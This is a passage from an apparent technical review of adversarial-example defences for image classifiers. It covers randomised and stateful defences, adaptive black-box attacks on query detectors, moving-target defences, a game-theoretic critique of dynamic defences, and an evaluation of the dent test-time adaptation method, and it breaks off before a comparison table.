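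The 50% figure is correct as a minimum, but the condition is slightly wrong. The minimum applies only if the model's most likely answer is wrong on at least one input, which is surely true of any real classifier. On such an input, the correct answer is no more likely than the wrong one, and the two probabilities add up to at most 1, so the correct answer has a probability of at most one half. Resubmitting that input therefore causes errors at least half the time, and almost always if the model is confident in its mistake. By contrast, a model that gave the correct answer with probability 0.6 on every input would have an error rate of 40%, with or without an attacker.

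### When one success is enough

The long-run error rate is a sensible measure for a spam filter, where the damage grows with the number of errors. For a locked door, a single error lets an attacker in, and randomness makes that more likely. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this effect the Nag Factor, after children who repeat a request until their parents give in.

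If a random classifier labels an input correctly with probability p, it labels all N independent submissions of that input correctly with probability p^N. With p = 0.9 and ten submissions, the chance of no error is 35%. If the defender instead draws the random numbers once and reuses them for every query, the classifier is either always right or always wrong on that input, so the chance of no error stays at 90% however many times the attacker submits it.

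The advantage of fixed random numbers holds only on average, although Lucas and colleagues present it as guaranteed. An unlucky draw can make the fixed version permanently wrong on an image that the random version usually gets right. Fixing the numbers also does nothing against an attacker who can move on to other images.

One test of the idea used randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of an image. On CIFAR-10, fresh noise gave lower accuracy against repeated attempts than fixed noise, even with 100 copies per vote.

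Lucas and colleagues also compared fresh and fixed noise under white-box gradient attacks. For smoothing, fresh noise made no difference once each vote used about five noisy copies. The results were less clear for DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model. DiffPure's accuracy under Auto-PGD was 88% with fresh noise, 83% when it alternated between two noise patterns and 67% with a single fixed pattern. Alternating among three patterns matched the accuracy with fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from removing the noise. That is fair, but a drop of 21 points is still substantial. These accuracies are upper bounds on robustness, so fresh noise may strengthen the defence or only weaken the attack.

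### The memorisation defence

Goodfellow proposed making the model's predictions depend on earlier queries. In his memorisation defence, the classifier stores every input it receives and abstains whenever one is repeated. This makes the defence dynamic, even though the model's parameters never change. Each misclassified image causes at most one error, so the attacker has to keep finding new ones, which occur at the natural rate r. The expected error rate under attack is therefore no higher than r, far below the 50% minimum for a random model with fixed probabilities. If the model cannot abstain, it can assign repeated inputs a random class, so an attacker who wants a particular one of k classes gets it with probability only 1/k.

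Honest users would suffer too, because they send duplicates. If two people receive the same legitimate email and both their mail programs query the same spam filter, the second query gets no answer. Treating every abstention as spam would stop the attacker, but it would also block newsletters. An ordinary benchmark wouldn't reveal this problem because its images are almost all different.

The defence is also easy to break. An attacker can turn a known mistake into a new input by adding a little noise, so the defender would have to reject near-duplicates as well. A white-box attacker can search offline on a copy of the model, collect m different mistakes and submit each once, for an error rate of 100%. With r = 0.02, finding 10,000 natural mistakes would take about 500,000 images, and perturbing the images would make the search much faster.

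Goodfellow offered memorisation only as a toy example of a changing rule that beats every fixed one in at least one setting. He hoped for models that update so unpredictably that a white-box attacker's stolen copy soon goes out of date. He doubted that dynamic behaviour would be enough by itself, and suggested combining it with abstention, query limits, and requests for the correct labels of suspicious inputs.

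### Detecting attacks from the query history

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) presents a more practical way to use past queries. To perturb a particular image, a black-box attacker usually has to submit hundreds or thousands of slight variations to find out which changes help, and the detector looks for these variations. A neural network first converts each query into 256 numbers, so that similar-looking images get similar numbers. The detector then averages the new query's distances from the 50 closest earlier queries from the same account. If the average is too small, the provider bans the account. Chen et al. set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training images if a user submitted them in random order.

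The defence doesn't stop a determined attacker, but it makes the attack more expensive. A standard attack that uses only the predicted labels always succeeded, but it triggered 288 detections on average, and the attacker would lose an account for each one. The best adaptive attack that Chen and colleagues found disguised its queries with a learned transformation. It succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 detections. If the defence stored only a fixed number of queries, an attacker could also avoid detection by flushing the history with random ones. They estimated that flushing a history of 10,000 queries would raise the price of one adversarial image from about $20 to $1,500.

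The detector offers little protection against the test-set attack, since an attacker who will accept any mistake can submit unrelated images. As Chen and colleagues concede, their classifier had 92% accuracy, so about 13 images would be enough to find a mistake. Resubmitting that mistake would trigger the detector, but only after the account had made at least 50 queries. The detector is also useless if the attacker obtains the model's parameters and can work offline.

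*Blacklight* (2020) criticised this design for clearing the history after each detection, which lets a persistent attacker continue from other accounts. The Blacklight detector instead stores compact fingerprints of queries from all accounts together and rejects any query whose fingerprint is too close to an earlier one. Existing attacks had a 0% success rate against it, which looked like a great improvement.

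However, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*, showed that this result depended on attacks that didn't adapt to the detector. They reproduced the 0% success rate for six attacks on CIFAR-10, then modified the attacks to learn from Blacklight's rejections. The modified attacks succeeded on 81% to 99% of images. One of them needed about 1,500 queries, compared with 900 against an undefended model, and the extra queries would add less than a dollar at commercial prices. In the most expensive case, the extra cost was about $18.

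Feng and colleagues made Blacklight's detection stricter by raising its similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.7. False alarms rose from 0.2% to 0.9% of ordinary images, but every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Standard attacks spread over 2 to 21 accounts succeeded at least 98% of the time against Chen and colleagues' detector. Several of these attacks had an easier goal than those in the original evaluation, because any wrong label counted as success.

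Any detector of this kind must balance missed attacks against false alarms. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of similarity measures. False alarms may be more common in practice than in tests on varied images, because honest users can have good reasons to submit similar ones. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity Approximations* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera. Attacks also keep improving. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports an attack that Blacklight never detected on ImageNet, although Blacklight detected nearly all the competing attacks every time.

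### Moving-target defences

When Goodfellow called for models that are moving targets, he borrowed an idea from computer security. A moving-target defence keeps changing a property of a system so that what an attacker has learned goes out of date. Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight (2011), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, argued that the benefits are often much smaller than one would expect. They studied servers that use a random key to disguise a property that an attack relies on, such as where data sits in memory, and calculated what a defender gains by changing the key repeatedly.

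How much changing the key helps depends on how the attack works. It doesn't help if the attack doesn't rely on the disguised property. If the attacker guesses whole keys, changing the key after every guess at most doubles the work. With K possible keys, an attacker needs about K/2 guesses on average when the key is fixed, because each wrong guess can be ruled out, and K when the key changes after every guess.

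Frequent key changes help most against an attacker who learns the key piece by piece. If the key has four bytes and the attacker can test one byte at a time, 4 × 256 = 1,024 probes are always enough. If the defender changes the key every 100 probes, the formula of Evans and colleagues implies that the attacker needs about 250,000 probes for a 90% chance of success. They still consider that rate of change ineffective. Changing the key every four probes raises the required number of probes to about 40 billion, but may put too much load on a busy server.

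A black-box attack that refines a perturbation over hundreds of queries builds on earlier responses, so frequent changes to the model might disrupt it. The test-set attack doesn't use information from failed queries, so changing the model doesn't lengthen the search unless the new model makes fewer errors. Once an attacker has found a mistake, changing the model prevents them from repeating it only if the new model doesn't share it. The success of transfer attacks suggests that new models often do.

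The only direct test in this report of moving-target defences for classifiers had discouraging results. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) examined malware detectors that switch between several models or regenerate them. Attackers often evaded these detectors on both Android and Windows, even without knowing that the models changed. They succeeded more often when they first checked that an adversarial example fooled several of their own substitute models.

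## Static and dynamic prediction compared formally

Moving-target defences change a model regardless of its inputs. Wang and colleagues instead propose defences that examine an input before deciding how to change. They argue that this gives the defender the last move, because the attacker has to commit to a perturbation before the defence responds. One version of this argument is a theorem, but it assumes that the defender already knows the correct label, which is what the classifier is supposed to predict.

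### The two prediction rules

A static classifier computes f(x; θ), where the parameters θ depend only on training data. Wang and colleagues write the output of a dynamic defence as

f(g(x; Σ); θ + Δ)

Here g is a transformation of the input (such as a blur), Σ stands for its settings, and Δ is a change to the parameters. The defence sets Σ and Δ after it receives the test inputs. If g leaves the input unchanged and Δ is zero, the formula reduces to the static classifier.

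Many dynamic defences use only half of this formula. Input purification changes the input and keeps Δ at zero, while model adaptation changes the parameters and leaves the input unchanged. Croce and colleagues make this distinction and count changes to a network's intermediate features as model adaptation, which makes sense because adding an offset to a feature has the same effect as changing a bias parameter.

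Some defences need a whole batch of inputs before they can update. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning*, describe the contest with such a defence as a game:

1. The defender trains a model F on labelled training data D.
2. The attacker, who knows F, D and the defender's update procedure Γ, perturbs a batch of test inputs within the budget. The defender receives the perturbed batch U′ without labels.
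3. The defender computes an updated model Γ(F, D, U′) and uses it to classify U′.

The attacker tries to maximise the updated model's loss on this batch. The perturbed images affect that loss both as the inputs to classify and as the data used to update the model.

A static defence is the special case of a dynamic defence in which Γ returns F whatever the batch contains, so the best dynamic defence can't be worse than the best static one. A particular dynamic defence still can be, and four of the nine that Croce and colleagues tested made the underlying network less robust.

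### Borderline cases

A defence is dynamic if test inputs affect Σ or Δ. Most systems are easy to classify this way, but a few are not.

| System | What depends on test inputs | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Blur of fixed strength | Nothing | Static |
| Blur with its strength optimised at test time | Σ | Dynamic |
| Randomised smoothing | Nothing, since the noise ignores the image | Static, with randomness |
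| Batch normalisation, stored statistics | Nothing | Static |
| Batch normalisation, test-batch statistics | Δ | Dynamic |
| Network that stops early on easy images | The amount of computation, by a rule learned in training | Static |
| Memory of earlier queries | The stored history | Dynamic |

A fixed blur alters every test image in the same way, so an engineer could make it the first layer of f. It can still have a large effect. Wang and colleagues added a fixed blur to an undefended CIFAR-10 network and attacked it with AutoAttack at a small ℓ∞ budget of 1.5/255. Robust accuracy rose from 8.8% to 25.8%, and clean accuracy fell from 95.6% to 86.2%.

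Researchers disagree about whether randomised smoothing is a static defence. Wang and colleagues call it static because the noise doesn't depend on the test data. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, call it partly active, their term for a defence that computes after the input arrives. They add that a developer could make it static by building the smoothing into the published model. Calling it static fits the definition better, because smoothing treats clean and attacked images the same way.

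A batch normalisation layer subtracts a mean from each feature and divides the result by a standard deviation. During training, the layer computes both statistics from the current batch. After training, it normally uses stored averages, which makes the network static. Recomputing the statistics from each test batch makes the network dynamic, even though no optimisation takes place, and the prediction for one image then depends on the other images in the batch.

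Networks that stop early on easy images, or choose which of their components to run, also treat different inputs differently, but they use a rule learned in training and fixed afterwards. Wang and colleagues separate these networks from their own method, which runs an optimisation at test time. SODEF is harder to classify because its parameters are frozen but it solves a differential equation for every input. Croce and colleagues count it as dynamic because they regard solving the equation as a form of optimisation. The distinction here is mostly a convention, and robustness does not depend on it.

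Goodfellow's memorisation defence is dynamic because its answers depend on earlier queries. The same input submitted twice can therefore get different answers without any randomness.

### The argument from the last move

The case for dynamic defence has four premises:

1. An iterative gradient attack optimises a perturbation against the deployed predictor.
2. A static predictor cannot respond to that perturbation.
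3. A dynamic defence responds after the attacker has chosen the perturbation, so the defender moves last.
4. Moving last is an advantage.

If all four are true, a dynamic defence should be able to withstand some perturbations that defeat a static one.

Premise 4 is a standard result in game theory. Write a for the pair (Σ, Δ), and L(δ, a) for the loss on the correct label when the attacker chooses the perturbation δ and the defender chooses the adaptation a. The result is

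max over δ of min over a of L(δ, a) ≤ min over a of max over δ of L(δ, a)

On the left, the attacker commits first and the defender picks the best reply, while on the right the roles are reversed.

To prove it, take any perturbation δ and any adaptation a. The lowest loss that the defender could reach against δ is no higher than L(δ, a). The highest loss that the attacker could cause against a is no lower than L(δ, a). Therefore

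min over a′ of L(δ, a′) ≤ L(δ, a) ≤ max over δ′ of L(δ′, a)

The left end depends only on δ and the right end only on a. Since the inequality holds for every pair, it also holds for the δ that maximises the left end and the a that minimises the right end, which proves the result.

A small game shows how large the advantage can be. The attacker can add either fine noise or smooth shading to an image, and the defender can either blur the image or leave it alone. An entry of 1 means the classifier makes an error.

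| Perturbation | Leave alone | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Fine noise | 1 | 0 |
| Smooth shading | 0 | 1 |

A defender who commits first always loses, because the attacker has a perturbation that defeats either choice, but one who moves last always wins. The left side of the inequality is therefore 0 and the right side is 1.

Moving last helps a defender only to the extent that different perturbations need different responses. If blurring also removed the shading, for example, the defender could blur every image and would gain nothing by waiting.

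Chen and colleagues prove a version of the inequality for whole batches. The dynamic defender has a further advantage in this setting because it can use a new model for each batch, while a static defender needs a single model to handle every batch that might arrive.

### The missing label

The flaw is that L contains the correct label. The left side of the inequality describes a defender who receives the perturbed image, looks up the right answer and adapts the model to give it. Such a defender could ignore the image completely. If Δ can raise the logit of any class by any amount, there is always an adaptation that produces the correct label, however large the perturbation.

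Chen and colleagues reach the same conclusion for batches. If the defender moves last and can choose from models rich enough to fit any labelling of the batch, the loss is always zero. They acknowledge that this gives no insight into whether a good defence exists for a defender who has only unlabelled test inputs.

A real defence has to minimise a substitute loss that it can compute without the label. Let a(x) be the adaptation that minimises the substitute for a received input x. The attacker then faces the problem

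max over δ of L(δ, a(x + δ))

This value is at least as high as the left side of the inequality, because a defender with the label would do at least as well against every perturbation. But it can also be higher than the right side, so the dynamic defence can be worse than a static one.

To illustrate this with the game above, suppose that blurring now gives the right answer against both perturbations, so a static defence that always blurs makes no errors. The dynamic defence instead picks whichever option gives the prediction with the lower entropy, the substitute that Wang and colleagues use in their defence, dent. Entropy measures how spread out the predicted probabilities are, so it is low when the classifier is confident. Suppose also that there are two classes, and that fine noise makes the classifier 95% confident in the wrong class if the image is left alone and 80% confident in the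 right class if it is blurred. The entropies are 0.20 and 0.50, so the dynamic defence, despite moving last, leaves the image alone and makes an error that the static defence avoids.

Confidence is an especially poor substitute because attacked images often produce confident errors. When a two-class model adapts to a single input, lowering the entropy in small steps can never correct a mistake, because the predicted class's probability would have to pass through 50%, where entropy is highest. Predictions can change with more classes, or when a whole batch shares one update, but the objective still rewards a change towards a confident wrong answer as much as one towards a confident right answer.

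Croce and colleagues examined a defence that adjusts each image to increase the classifier's confidence in the label it already predicts. The prediction stays the same apart from rare numerical errors, so the defence cannot make the classifier more robust. Its developers still reported a robust accuracy of 79.2% on CIFAR-10, because near-certain predictions flatten the loss, which weakens attacks that rely on confidence scores. When Croce and colleagues used an attack that uses only predicted labels, robust accuracy fell to 66.6%, the same as without the defence.

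A better substitute would help, but sometimes the received input doesn't contain enough information to recover the label. Suppose two images with different labels are both within ε of a third. An attacker can turn either of them into that third image. The defender then receives the same input in both cases, so any single answer is wrong for at least one of them. Answering at random doesn't avoid this, because the probabilities of the two correct labels add up to at most 1, so the average error over the two cases is at least 50%. No amount of computation at test time can lower that bound. The inequality doesn't reflect this limit because it allows the defender to use a different label in each case.

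### The composition objection

Premise 3 is also doubtful. Suppose that a dynamic defence is deterministic and resets after every input. The input x then determines both Σ and Δ, and the whole system computes

F(x) = f(g(x; Σ(x)); θ + Δ(x))

F is one fixed function. A white-box attacker can run it on as many candidate inputs as they like before submitting any, and can look for a δ that maximises L(F(x + δ), y). This is the same problem as attacking a static classifier, with F in place of f. The defender made their real choice, the rule that turns inputs into adaptations, before the attack began, so in this sense the attacker still moves last.

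The same objection applies to a defence that resets after each batch, except that F takes a batch as its input. To compute F exactly, the attacker has to know or control the other images in the batch.

Dent is a defence of this kind. Wang and colleagues say that its updates are deterministic given the input, the model and any earlier updates, and that its parameters reset between batches. They argue that the attacker's gradient is always stale, because each new perturbation is based on the model as adapted to the previous one. This is true of an attacker who treats the adapted parameters as constants, but not of one who simulates the update and accounts for how Σ and Δ would change with each candidate. The attacker can also carry out every step offline and submit only the final perturbation, so they don't have to take turns with the defender.

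Computing F is much easier than computing its gradient through dozens of optimisation steps. Chen and colleagues avoid this difficulty with their Greedy Model Space Attack. The attacker perturbs a batch, runs the defender's update on it and saves the resulting model. The next perturbation has to fool all the models saved so far, and the cycle repeats. Because adversarial examples tend to transfer between similar models, the attack doesn't need the gradient of the update. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (2021) uses the same attack to test dent.

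The composition objection rules out only the argument from timing. F could still be more robust than f because it is a better function. An adversarially trained network is also a fixed function, and the best ones protect most CIFAR-10 images at the usual budget. Testing whether F is more robust than f requires attacking F as a whole.

Gluch and colleagues raise the same issue about their own formal framework. If a defender published the entire test-time procedure as the model, which is possible in principle, there would be no distinction between static and dynamic defences. In their framework, the distinction holds only when the procedure exceeds the size limit for a published model.

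### The linear classifier with a dynamic defence

The linear classifier from the first section illustrates both points. It has weights (2, −1, 0.5), and a positive score is correct for the example input (0.28, 0.06, 0.20). With a budget of 0.2 per feature, the gradient attack moved the input to (0.08, 0.26, 0), which scores −0.10.

One dynamic defence checks whether the absolute score is below a threshold. If it is, the defence replaces each of the three features with their mean and recomputes the score. A score near zero may indicate an attack, and averaging is meant to remove the differences between features that the attack relies on. The weights add up to 1.5, so the new score is 1.5 times the mean.

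With a threshold of 0.3, the defence corrects the error caused by the old attack. The score of −0.10 triggers averaging, the mean is 0.113, and the final score is 0.17. An evaluator who only transferred the old attack would record a success for the defence.

An attacker who knows about the defence can choose (0.08, −0.10, 0) instead. (These features can be negative because they are not pixels.) This input is within the budget and scores 0.26, so the original classifier would get it right. But the score is below the threshold, so the defence averages the features, which changes the score to −0.01 and causes the error.

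It is surprisingly easy for PGD to miss this attack, even when the evaluator runs it on the complete system. With a step size of 0.1, the attack goes as follows:

| Step | Input | First score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.28, 0.06, 0.20) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | (0.18, 0.16, 0.10) | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 2 | (0.08, 0.06, 0.00) | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | (0.08, −0.04, 0.00) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 4 | (0.08, −0.14, 0.00) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
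| 5 | (0.08, −0.04, 0.00) | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Once averaging begins, all three features count equally, so the attacker lowers all of them as far as the budget allows. At step 4 the first score reaches the threshold and averaging switches off. The gradient then points back towards the previous input, so the attack alternates between the same two inputs forever. Halving the step size after step 3 would have given (0.08, −0.09, 0), with a final score of −0.005. Auto-PGD halves its step size when progress stalls, which is one reason to prefer it to PGD with a fixed step.

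With a threshold of 0.2, the defence really does work on this input. An attack can succeed in only two ways:

- **Without averaging.** The first score would have to be −0.2 or lower. The lowest score within the budget is −0.10.
- **With averaging.** The mean of the features (p, q, r) would have to be zero or negative, so q ≤ −p − r. The first score, 2p − q + 0.5r, is then at least 3p + 1.5r. Within the budget p is at least 0.08 and r is at least 0, so the first score is at least 0.24. That is above the threshold, and the defence would not average.

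No permitted perturbation succeeds, even for an attacker with complete knowledge and unlimited computation. The same reasoning applies to any threshold above 0.10 and up to 0.24. The attacker can simulate this defence perfectly, and an engineer could have written the rule as a static classifier before deployment. The improvement comes entirely from a better decision rule for this input.

The defence can also misclassify an input that nobody has attacked. Take the input (0.10, 0.40, 0.10), whose correct class is negative. The original classifier correctly gives it a score of −0.15, but the defence averages the features and wrongly gives it 0.30. No other response could make both this input and the earlier one safe, because both are within 0.2 of (0.08, 0.26, 0), and a defender who receives that point can't tell which input the attacker started from.

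### What a white-box attacker cannot simulate

The composition objection fails if the attacker can't compute what the defence will do. This can happen because the defence makes random choices, because it depends on information the attacker doesn't have, or because predicting it takes too much compute.

Private randomness means random choices that the defender makes after the attacker has committed to an input. Chen and colleagues assume the attacker knows everything except these choices. In the original two-by-two game, the defender could toss a coin to decide whether to blur, which doesn't require knowing the label. Either perturbation would then succeed half the time, which is better for the defender than certain defeat.

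Randomised smoothing depends on keeping its noise secret when it uses few noisy copies of the input. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker who knew the exact noise in advance could easily defeat a vote over a small number of copies. An attacker who doesn't know the noise has to find a perturbation that works on average. The usual method, expectation over transformation, averages gradients over many noise samples that the attacker draws. This takes more computation but doesn't require knowing the defender's noise. Static defences can also use private randomness that doesn't depend on the input, so such randomness is not a reason to prefer dynamic defences.

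Hidden state is information on the defender's side that affects predictions, such as earlier queries, updates that carry over from one batch to the next, or other people's images in the same batch. Even an attacker with a full copy of the code can only guess at it. How well it is hidden depends on the setting. Croce and colleagues note that the attacker of a batch defence may control one image or the whole batch, and an attacker who controls the whole batch knows the other images.

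Hidden state can also change a model's predictions only to a limited extent. Goodfellow observes that a model which keeps moving its decision boundary must keep it fairly close to the true one, or it will misclassify ordinary inputs. The model therefore has to behave predictably near the true boundary whatever its state, and he suggests that it should decline to answer there. Accumulated updates may also cause the model to drift, which Wang and colleagues list as a possible difficulty for dynamic defences. Resetting the model prevents drift but also removes the hidden state and brings back the composition objection.

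Finally, an attacker who knows everything about a defence may still lack the computation to simulate it. The defences that Croce and colleagues tested took between 2 and 518 times as long per prediction as the static networks underneath. However, this slows the defender by the same factor. Suppose that an attack needs 1,000 evaluations and that the defence makes each one take 100 times as much computation. The attacker's computation rises from 1,000 units to 100,000, while the defender's computation for classifying one image rises from 1 to 100, so the attacker still needs 1,000 times as much as the defender. The defender must also do the extra computation for every ordinary image, whereas the attacker does it only for the images they attack.

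Extra computation favours the defender only if it also increases the number of evaluations an attack needs, or if the attacker has a fixed budget that the simulation would exceed. Croce and colleagues suggest that extra work by the defender might force even more work on the attacker, but none of the defences they tested convincingly did this. Gluch and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that computing after the input arrives can beat every published model of limited size, though only on tasks they constructed for the proof.

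## Updating the model by entropy minimisation

Wang and colleagues based dent, short for defensive entropy minimisation, on the last-move argument. When a batch of images arrives, dent adjusts a small part of the network to make its predictions on that batch more confident, then classifies the images. In 2021 this appeared to raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 percentage points, but nearly all of the gain disappeared when dent was re-evaluated with a better-suited attack.

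### Tent, the method behind dent

Dent is a modified version of tent, which several of the same researchers designed for images degraded by blur, noise or bad weather. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) observed in *Tent* that a network's confident predictions on such images are more often correct, and that heavier corruption raises both the entropy of the predictions and the loss. Lowering the entropy, which requires no labels, might therefore also lower the error.

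On CIFAR-10 with the heaviest corruption, a network without adaptation had an error rate of 40.8%. Tent reduced this to 14.3%, but most of the improvement came from recomputing the batch normalisation statistics from the test images, which alone reduced it to 17.3%.

Tent can also make a network less accurate. It raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8% for a network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits and tested on photographed house numbers. A network that is wrong about most images probably can't learn much from its own confidence, and an undefended network under attack is also wrong about most images.

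### What dent does to each batch

Dent minimises the entropy of the predictions,

H = −Σ p_c · log p_c

where p_c is the probability that the network gives to class c, and the sum is over all classes. It changes only the batch normalisation layers. After normalising a feature with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, each of these layers multiplies it by a scale γ and adds a shift β. For each batch, dent does the following:

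1. It starts from the parameters that the network had after training.
2. It runs the batch through the network. Each normalisation layer can either recompute μ and σ from the batch or keep the stored values.
3. It computes the entropy of the predictions and the gradient of that entropy with respect to every γ and β.
4. It changes γ and β by a small step that lowers the entropy.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, usually 10 to 30 times in total.
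6. It classifies the batch with the updated network.
7. It discards the updates before the next batch.

The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of a typical network's parameters. The method updates only these because updating every parameter never improved on the original network in the *Tent* experiments.

Dent can also blur the images before they enter the network. It learns the width of the blur by the same gradient steps, so it can blur attacked images heavily and leave clean ones almost untouched. Wang and colleagues used the blur only with networks that had no adversarial training, since it did not help the others further.

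The main differences from tent are the blur, the repeated steps and the reset. By default, tent takes one step per batch, applies it only from the next batch onwards and never resets.

### How dent+ differs

Dent uses one set of scales and shifts for all the images in a batch, while dent+ gives each image its own set, which makes the adaptation much more flexible. But as Wang and colleagues had explained in *Tent*, the easiest way to minimise the entropy of a single prediction is to give all the probability to whichever class is already ahead. Tent avoids this by sharing parameters across the whole batch.

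Dent+ instead adds a term that encourages the predictions in a batch to cover many classes. Apart from constants, its objective is to minimise

(average entropy of each prediction) − (entropy of the average prediction)

The first part makes each prediction more confident. The second part penalises the network for putting most of the batch in a few classes. If the batch contains only one image, or identical copies of one image, the average prediction is the same as each individual one, so the two parts cancel, the gradient is zero and dent+ does nothing.

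### The stale gradient and the reset

The gradient that Wang and colleagues call stale leaves out how dent's update responds to a change in the input. The full effect of a small change in the input x on the loss L is

dL/dx = ∂L/∂x + (∂L/∂Δ) · (dΔ/dx)

where Δ stands for the updates to the scales and shifts. The first term holds the adapted parameters constant, while the second accounts for how the adaptation itself would change. In the code sketch that accompanies dent, the updates happen outside the chain of operations that the software differentiates. An attack that simply runs on dent therefore gets only the first term. This makes the gradient inaccurate, but it doesn't show that the adversarial examples have gone away.

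They also claim that an attacker never faces the same defence twice, which is hard to reconcile with the reset. If an attacker submits the same batch twice, dent starts from the same parameters, makes the same updates and gives the same predictions. A different batch leads to different parameters, but these depend only on that batch, not on earlier attempts.

An attacker who controls a whole batch can therefore still use Goodfellow's test-set attack. They find one image that the original network misclassifies and fill a batch with copies of it. Dent+ doesn't update the network, so every copy gets the same wrong label. Plain dent does update it, but this mostly raises the network's confidence in the mistake.

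Keeping the updates between batches would make the network a real moving target, but it would also let an attacker influence how the network treats later images. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) found that entropy minimisation without further precautions is very sensitive to poisoned test data, particularly images that produce uncertain predictions. Ignoring high-entropy images helped, as did augmenting the images and averaging the updates so that the model changed slowly. The survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) notes that errors can also build up without an attacker. Resetting the network between batches is therefore probably safer.

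### Results reported for dent

Wang and colleagues added dent to existing networks and ran AutoAttack directly on the combined system. The table gives CIFAR-10 results at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for three adversarially trained networks, each named after the lead researcher who trained it. Dent took 30 steps and dent+ took six.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Static, attacked | With dent | With dent+ |
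|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon (2019) | 89.6% | 59.5% | 74.7% | 82.3% |
| Wong (2020) | 83.3% | 43.2% | 52.3% | 71.8% |
| Ding (2020) | 88.0% | 41.4% | 47.6% | 64.4% |

Under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, dent+ raised the accuracy of three networks from 66–68% to 81–85%. Their clean accuracy hardly changed.

These would be extraordinary gains. An accuracy of 82.3% is more than eight points above the network that led RobustBench in April 2026, and Wang and colleagues got it from a 2019 network without retraining. The Carmon network's accuracy with dent also rose with more steps, from 68.3% after 20 to 74.7% after 30 and 76.1% after 40.

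Recomputing the normalisation statistics, which had produced most of the improvement in tent, was less useful here. Used alone, it lowered the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 43.8% to 41.8%. Updating only the scales and shifts instead raised accuracy to 49.9%, and doing both gave 50.4%. Wang and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may already estimate the statistics of attacked images well, so that recomputing them mainly adds noise.

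Dent also appeared to help a network with no adversarial training, though only against much smaller perturbations. All the steps in the next table update the scales and shifts, and those in the last row also update the blur.

| Blur | Steps | Clean accuracy | Attacked, ℓ∞ 1.5/255 | Attacked, ℓ2 0.2 | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 95.6% | 8.8% | 9.2% | 1 |
| None | 1 | 95.6% | 15.0% | 13.5% | 3.6 |
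| Fixed | 0 | 86.2% | 25.8% | 23.6% | 1 |
| Fixed | 10 | 86.3% | 37.6% | 30.9% | 25.9 |
| Learned | 10 | 92.5% | 45.4% | 36.5% | 26.1 |

Learning the blur recovered most of the clean accuracy lost with a fixed blur, because the learned blur was almost zero on clean images. This gain is probably real, since it doesn't depend on the strength of the attack.

Ten steps require about 25.9 times as many operations as the static network. For a larger network on ImageNet, 30 steps took 75.9 times as long as an ordinary prediction. Dent+ uses about as much computation per step as dent, so its six steps need considerably less than dent's 30.

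Wang and colleagues also tried AutoAttack Plus, a version with a larger computational budget, which lowered the robust accuracy in the last row from 45.4% to 38.3%. They call reductions like this small and conclude that standard AutoAttack is sufficient for evaluating dent. But a seven-point drop from running a similar attack for longer suggests that the original figure was well above the real robust accuracy.

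### The developers' two adaptive tests

Wang and colleagues devised two adaptive attacks because a standard attack might miss weaknesses specific to dent. In one, the attacker runs AutoAttack offline on the static network, then submits the finished images to dent, so dent cannot react while the attacker is still working.

| Attack computed on | Tested on | No adversarial training, 1.5/255 | Adversarially trained, 8/255 |
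|---|---|---|---|
| Static network | Static network | 11.6% | 42.0% |
| Static network | Dent | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| Dent | Dent | 21.2% | 50.4% |

They took the middle row as evidence that the last move remains an advantage. The 82.5% is striking for a network that otherwise fails on almost every attacked image. But AutoAttack is a poor source of transfer attacks, and the static network probably misclassified many of these images by only a small margin.

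In the last column, the attack that ignored dent lowered accuracy slightly further than the attack that ran on dent itself. The gap was larger for ℓ2 attacks at a budget of 0.5, where accuracy was 50.2% under the attack that ignored dent and 53.0% under the attack that ran on it. This is a warning sign, because an attacker with access to the full defence should do at least as well as one without it. When they do worse, the attack is probably failing to use that access properly.

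The other adaptive test mixed attacked and clean images in the same batch, because the clean images might pull the shared update away from one that would help the attacked images. The most extreme batch had one attacked image and 15 clean ones, and Wang and colleagues measured accuracy only on the attacked image. Within ten steps, dent improved on the static network's 43.8% accuracy at every proportion they tried.

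They suggest that this is because clean images already have low entropy, so the attacked image contributes most of the gradient. This is plausible, but it depends on the attacked image having high entropy. An attacker could try to produce an image that the network misclassifies with high confidence, and neither test included such an attack.

### Transferring high-confidence errors

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* supplied the missing attack and tested it against dent+ with seven adversarially trained networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using the original settings and the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The attack searched for perturbations that would make the static network as confident as possible in a wrong class.

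It's hard to maximise confidence in a wrong class directly, so the attacker ran 100-step PGD 14 times on each image with easier losses. Five runs started from different random points and increased the gap between the highest wrong logit and the correct one. The other nine each targeted a particular wrong class. The attacker then kept the image with the highest probability for any wrong class and submitted it to dent+, whether or not it had fooled the static network.

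The next table compares this attack with AutoAttack on the same three networks. The static figures differ slightly from the earlier ones because they come from only 1,000 images.

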